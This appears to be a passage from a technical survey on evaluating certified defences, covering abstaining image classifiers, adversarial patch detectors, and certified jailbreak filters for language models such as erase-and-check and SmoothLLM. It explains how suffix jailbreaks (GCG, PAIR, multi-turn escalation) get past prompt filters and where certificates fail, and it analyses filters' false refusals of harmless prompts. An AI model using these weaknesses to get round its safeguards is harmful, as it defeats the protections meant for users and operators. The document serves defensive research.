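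Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images at 8/255, but the verifier left only 57.55% unproved. If the verifier is sound, an attack can't succeed on more images than it leaves unproved. The same difference in counting may explain the discrepancy, since the figures would be compatible if the attack count included abstentions on clean images. The figures may also come from different networks, because the clean accuracies differ by 0.28 points.

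An ordinary certified classifier can do as well at 16/255 without a trained reject output. The MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues had a VRA of 35.41% at 8/255. If a system uses this network and answers only when it can certify the received image at 8/255, then by Tramèr's converse its robust accuracy with detection is at least 35.41% at 16/255. The network with a trained reject output is still faster in use, because it needs only one run per image, while the alternative has to run a slow verifier every time.

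Certified detectors differ in what they guarantee. In an earlier framework by Shumailov and co-authors, every flagged input is provably adversarial, but some attacks go unflagged. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) instead presents a detector that provably refuses every adversarial example within an ℓ2 limit, but also refuses some clean inputs.

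### Detecting adversarial patches

A certified patch detector attaches a warning to some predictions. It certifies an unaltered image if any patch that causes a misclassification would also trigger a warning. The standard method, used in PatchCensor and ViP, applies the same kind of covering masks as PatchCURE. It certifies an image if every masked copy gets the true class, and it warns if any masked copy gets a different class from the whole image. Any patch that makes the network misclassify a certified image therefore triggers a warning, because one of the masks hides the patch and that masked copy still gets the true class.

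*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced HiCert, which also certifies images whose masked copies sometimes get a wrong class, provided the network's confidence in each wrong class is below a threshold τ. To keep these certificates sound, HiCert also warns whenever a masked copy gets the same class as the whole image but with confidence below τ. A patch can't remove this low confidence, because the mask that covers the patch produces the same masked copy as before the attack.

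Three ratios on unaltered images describe such a detector:

- certified accuracy is the share of all images that are correctly classified and certified;
- the false alert ratio is the share of correctly classified images that trigger a warning;
- the false silent ratio is the share of misclassified images that do not.

The table gives the ImageNet results for patches 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image. The base network classifies 82.5% of images correctly.

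| Detector | Certified accuracy | False alert ratio | False silent ratio | Correct, certified and silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard masking | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% | 13.7% |

Certified accuracy rises with τ because it counts images that trigger a warning even without a patch. At τ = 1, HiCert behaves like the always-abstaining classifier. It warns on every image and certifies every image, so its certified accuracy equals the base network's accuracy. The last column, which excludes images with a false alert, is the closest equivalent of robust accuracy with detection. The detectors rank in the opposite order on this measure.

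HiCert may still be the better choice where a silent mistake could do serious harm, such as at a security checkpoint. At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of its silent predictions on unaltered images are correct, compared with 91.3% for standard masking. In a real patch attack on ImageNet images, it detected every harmful version the attack produced for 94% of images, compared with 67.2% for standard masking. However, it also gives a warning on more than half of all unaltered images.

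Other patch defences try to recover the correct class, which is harder than warning of an attack. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training the base network to handle masked images raised the certified accuracy of one such defence, PatchCleanser, from 4.8% to 60.0% on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.4 percentage points. The test used 2,000 images and one training run per setting. Standard masking had a certified accuracy of 74.3% for detection on the same data set, but with a different base network and a slightly smaller patch.

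### Figures to report together

The table lists what a report on an abstaining classifier should contain, with values from the ten-input example. A report on a patch detector should also give the false alert and false silent ratios and split certified accuracy into images with and without a warning.

| Figure | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Results on unaltered inputs | 80% correct, 10% abstained, 10% wrong | Shows how many ordinary inputs the system turns away |
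| Standard robust error | 70% | Allows comparison with classifiers that never abstain |
| Robust error with detection | 30% | Shows how often an adversary can cause a wrong answer, with clean failures included |
| Total robust loss and its charge ℓ | 52%, ramp with t = 1 | Reveals rejections of very small changes |
| Source of each error figure | Exact, by construction | Attacks give a lower bound on the error and verifiers an upper bound |
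| Rule and threshold for abstaining | Not specified | The threshold must stay the same for clean and attacked inputs |
| Best known robust accuracy at ε/2 without abstaining | Not applicable to invented data | Lets readers check whether the claim is plausible |

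## Measuring certified prompt filters for language models

Many services built on language models run a filter that reads each prompt (the user's written request) and refuses it if it looks harmful. An adversary can attempt a jailbreak, which means adding text to a harmful prompt to get it past the filter or past the model's own training to refuse.

Image threat models usually allow only changes too small to notice, but a jailbreak can add text that is gibberish and longer than the request. A certificate for a prompt filter therefore guarantees that a harmful prompt stays flagged after any addition of up to d tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model divides text).

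### How erase-and-check works

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that gives any existing filter this guarantee. In its simplest version, the adversary may add text only at the end of the prompt.

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
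3. Refuse the prompt if the filter flagged any version. Otherwise, pass it to the model.

If an adversary appends 6 tokens to a harmful prompt of 16, the sixth erasure restores the original prompt exactly. A filter that flags the original will flag it again here, whatever the 6 tokens were. Therefore, for any addition of up to d tokens,

detection rate on attacked prompts ≥ filter's detection rate on the same prompts unaltered.

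An evaluator can measure the right-hand side without running any attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to label prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. The 92% has a sampling margin of about ±2.3 points, and the perfect score on 120 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 97.5%.

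The certified rate doesn't depend on d, so Llama 2's rate is 92% whether the procedure erases 5 tokens or 500. A filter that flags every prompt has a certified rate of 100%, so the rate is informative only alongside the share of harmless prompts the filter refuses.

The guarantee covers only the filter's verdict, so the model may still give a harmful answer to a prompt that passes. It also covers only text added to a prompt. If an adversary rewords the request, the certificate helps only if the filter flags the new wording. The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of AdvBench prompts even when the adversary adds nothing.

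The theorem concerns tokens, but a deployed filter receives text. If the added text begins with letters that attach to the last word of the request, the tokeniser may merge letters from both into a single token. Erasing whole tokens then never restores the original request exactly. An evaluator should test for this with additions that join onto the final word.

### Why false refusals grow

Erase-and-check refuses a prompt if any version triggers the filter, so each extra check makes it more likely to refuse a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 20 checks would lead it to refuse about 2% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.999^20). A majority vote over the versions would produce fewer false refusals, but Kumar and colleagues show that such a vote could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens.

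Some false refusals would remain even with a perfect filter, as they do with an exact verifier for images. Suppose a moderator pastes in a dangerous request and adds, "Which rule does this message break?" The whole prompt is harmless, but it consists of a harmful prompt plus a few tokens, so the procedure must refuse it to meet the guarantee.

Kumar and colleagues report pass rates of 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT on harmless prompts with up to 20 tokens erased from the end. They also tested two broader threat models. In "insertion", the adversary adds one block of text anywhere in the prompt, and in "infusion", the added tokens can be scattered. The table gives the DistilBERT results on 120 harmless prompts. The number of checks is calculated for a prompt of 14 tokens, about the average length in the test.

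| Threat model | Most tokens erased | Checks | Harmless prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 96 | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| Insertion | 30 | 105 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Infusion | 2 | 106 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Infusion | 4 | 1,471 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Infusion | 6 | 6,476 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, a filter that ran 105 checks would refuse about 10% of harmless prompts. DistilBERT refused only two of the 120 harmless prompts, partly because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened versions of harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy fell faster. Kumar and colleagues stopped Llama 2's insertion test at 12 erased tokens because accuracy was falling and running time was rising.

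These results are hard to extend to real use because the prompts were short. Raising the limit on erased tokens from 10 to 30 barely changed the running time, since a 14-token prompt has few tokens left after 10 are erased. For a 200-token prompt, covering an inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes about 3,800 checks, but covering 6 scattered tokens takes about 85 billion, or roughly eight years at the measured speed.

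The prompts were also easy to classify. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful" prompts, and it produced questions about Marie Curie and solar energy. A classifier could separate these from AdvBench's harmful requests partly by style. A better test would include long prompts and harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

Kumar and colleagues don't certify that harmless prompts stay unflagged under attack, because users have no reason to get their own prompts refused. This is reasonable when the user writes the whole prompt. But if the prompt includes a web page or an email, whoever wrote that text could add a few words to force a refusal.

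### When harmful prompts are rare

Kumar and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts with Llama 2. In such a mixture, if a filter flags 92% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones, about 97% of the prompts it flags are harmful. Harmful prompts may be much rarer in ordinary use, which would lower that percentage.

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. A filter with a 2% false refusal rate would refuse about 2,000 harmless prompts and catch at most 100 harmful ones, so fewer than one refusal in 20 would be justified. With Llama 2's rates, the filter would catch 92 harmful prompts and refuse about 3,000 harmless ones, so about 3% of its refusals would be justified.

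For at least half the refusals to be justified, the false refusal rate has to be about 0.1% or lower. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no refusals. Two refusals in 120 harmless prompts are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.9%. An evaluator should therefore report the number of harmless prompts tested, their lengths, and the expected share of harmful prompts in use.

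### SmoothLLM's conditional guarantee

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tried to protect the model's answer as well. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A separate program judges whether each response is harmful, and the defence returns a response whose judgement matches the majority.

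The defense was designed for attacks that use automated search to find a harmful suffix. One such attack, GCG, succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models. Random changes to 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

Let p be the chance that one altered copy produces no harmful response. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies do so, which has probability

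Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

To calculate p, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. Then p is the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters alters an average of 10 in the suffix. If k = 8, p is roughly 85%, and ten copies give a success probability of about 99.9%.

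Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false. It covers every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least k places, so it fails if even one of those strings also works. A weaker assumption would be enough for the proof, which uses this one only to find p. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a version that replaces the chance that a copy is harmless with the chance that k characters have changed.

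For a known attack, an evaluator can estimate p by sampling altered copies, with a Clopper–Pearson bound as in image smoothing. This isn't possible for attacks that don't exist yet, and an adversary may design one to survive random edits. Unlike an image certificate, the guarantee holds only for attacks that random edits easily break. Robey and colleagues tested an attack adapted to their defence and found it no stronger, which is useful evidence for the assumption that attacks break easily but doesn't prove it.

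Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using attacks built from 500 malicious prompts. Attack success fell quickly as more characters changed but levelled off above zero, at 1.3% in one fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2. PAIR, an attack that rephrases the request persuasively, was more resistant to character changes because it relies on meaning.

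They propose a weaker assumption, that a small share of copies may still succeed after k changes. With k = 6 and a share of 5%, p is at least 93% for the prompt above. They suggest using ten copies to reach a 95% success probability, although their formula gives 99.5% with two.

That probability may be too optimistic, because they estimate the 5% as an average over many attacks, while the formula needs a limit for each attack. If 5% of suffixes survive every random change and the rest survive none, the average is still 5%, but voting cannot stop the resistant suffixes, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it makes. An evaluator should estimate p separately for each attack and report the distribution. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also acknowledge that the curve has to be refitted for each model and attack, and they assume that the adversary doesn't adapt to the random copies.

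Random edits also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that a modified rule, which answers the unaltered prompt unless every copy produces a harmful response, avoided such a loss on an instruction-following test. As printed, however, the rule would also answer an attack prompt if even one copy failed to produce a harmful response, so an evaluator should check the code before relying on it.

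### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens instead of changing characters. A version of Llama 3 trained on such partial prompts votes on whether to refuse. They report that the success rate of gradient-search attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. "Benign utility" was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. Benign utility may not be the share of harmless prompts answered, but if it is, a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful would refuse about 5,900 harmless prompts for every 100,000 prompts it received.

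The certificate is less convincing than these results. Cheng and colleagues call it deterministic, but they estimate the vote from random samples, so the guarantee is probabilistic and holds with confidence 1 − α, where α is typically 0.001. The printed formula for the radius is also wrong. Let s be the share of partial prompts that contain no altered token. An adversary controls the other votes, so the leading class can lose a share of 1 − s and its rival can gain as much. The lead must therefore exceed 2(1 − s), but the paper requires only that it exceed 1 − 2s.

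The error is large. For example, suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, each partial prompt keeps 10 of them, and 90% of the votes are for refusal. Changing one token affects half the votes, so the share for refusal could fall to 40%. The printed condition certifies three changes here, but the correct one certifies none. The formal distance also compares prompts position by position, which suits replaced tokens but not added ones, because an insertion shifts every token after it. The measured attack success and utility don't depend on the radius formula, but any radius calculated from it would need to be recomputed.

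*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against synonym substitutions, but not against an added block of text.

An adversary can also spread an attack over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a bound on the chance that the conversation stays safe for one more turn, then multiplies it over the turns. A 95% bound per turn guarantees only a 60% chance of staying safe through 10 turns and 36% through 20. Liu and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 150 AdvBench prompts. The measured safety rates were above the certified bounds, even under an attack that escalates gradually. However, they state that the formal guarantee covers only small edits to reference messages (five characters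 in the main tests). The certificate therefore doesn't cover the gradual attack, and the safety rates measured under it are only empirical.

Liu and colleagues try to improve the bound with a "persistence" rate, the chance that a conversation stays safe for another turn and also keeps most of its safety margin. They claim a better guarantee when this rate exceeds the ordinary one-turn bound. But every turn that meets the stricter condition also meets the ordinary one, so the persistence rate can't be higher against the same worst-case adversary. They estimate the rate by sampling, which can miss the worst case, so an evaluator should treat an estimate above the one-turn bound as a sign of this problem, not as a stronger certificate.
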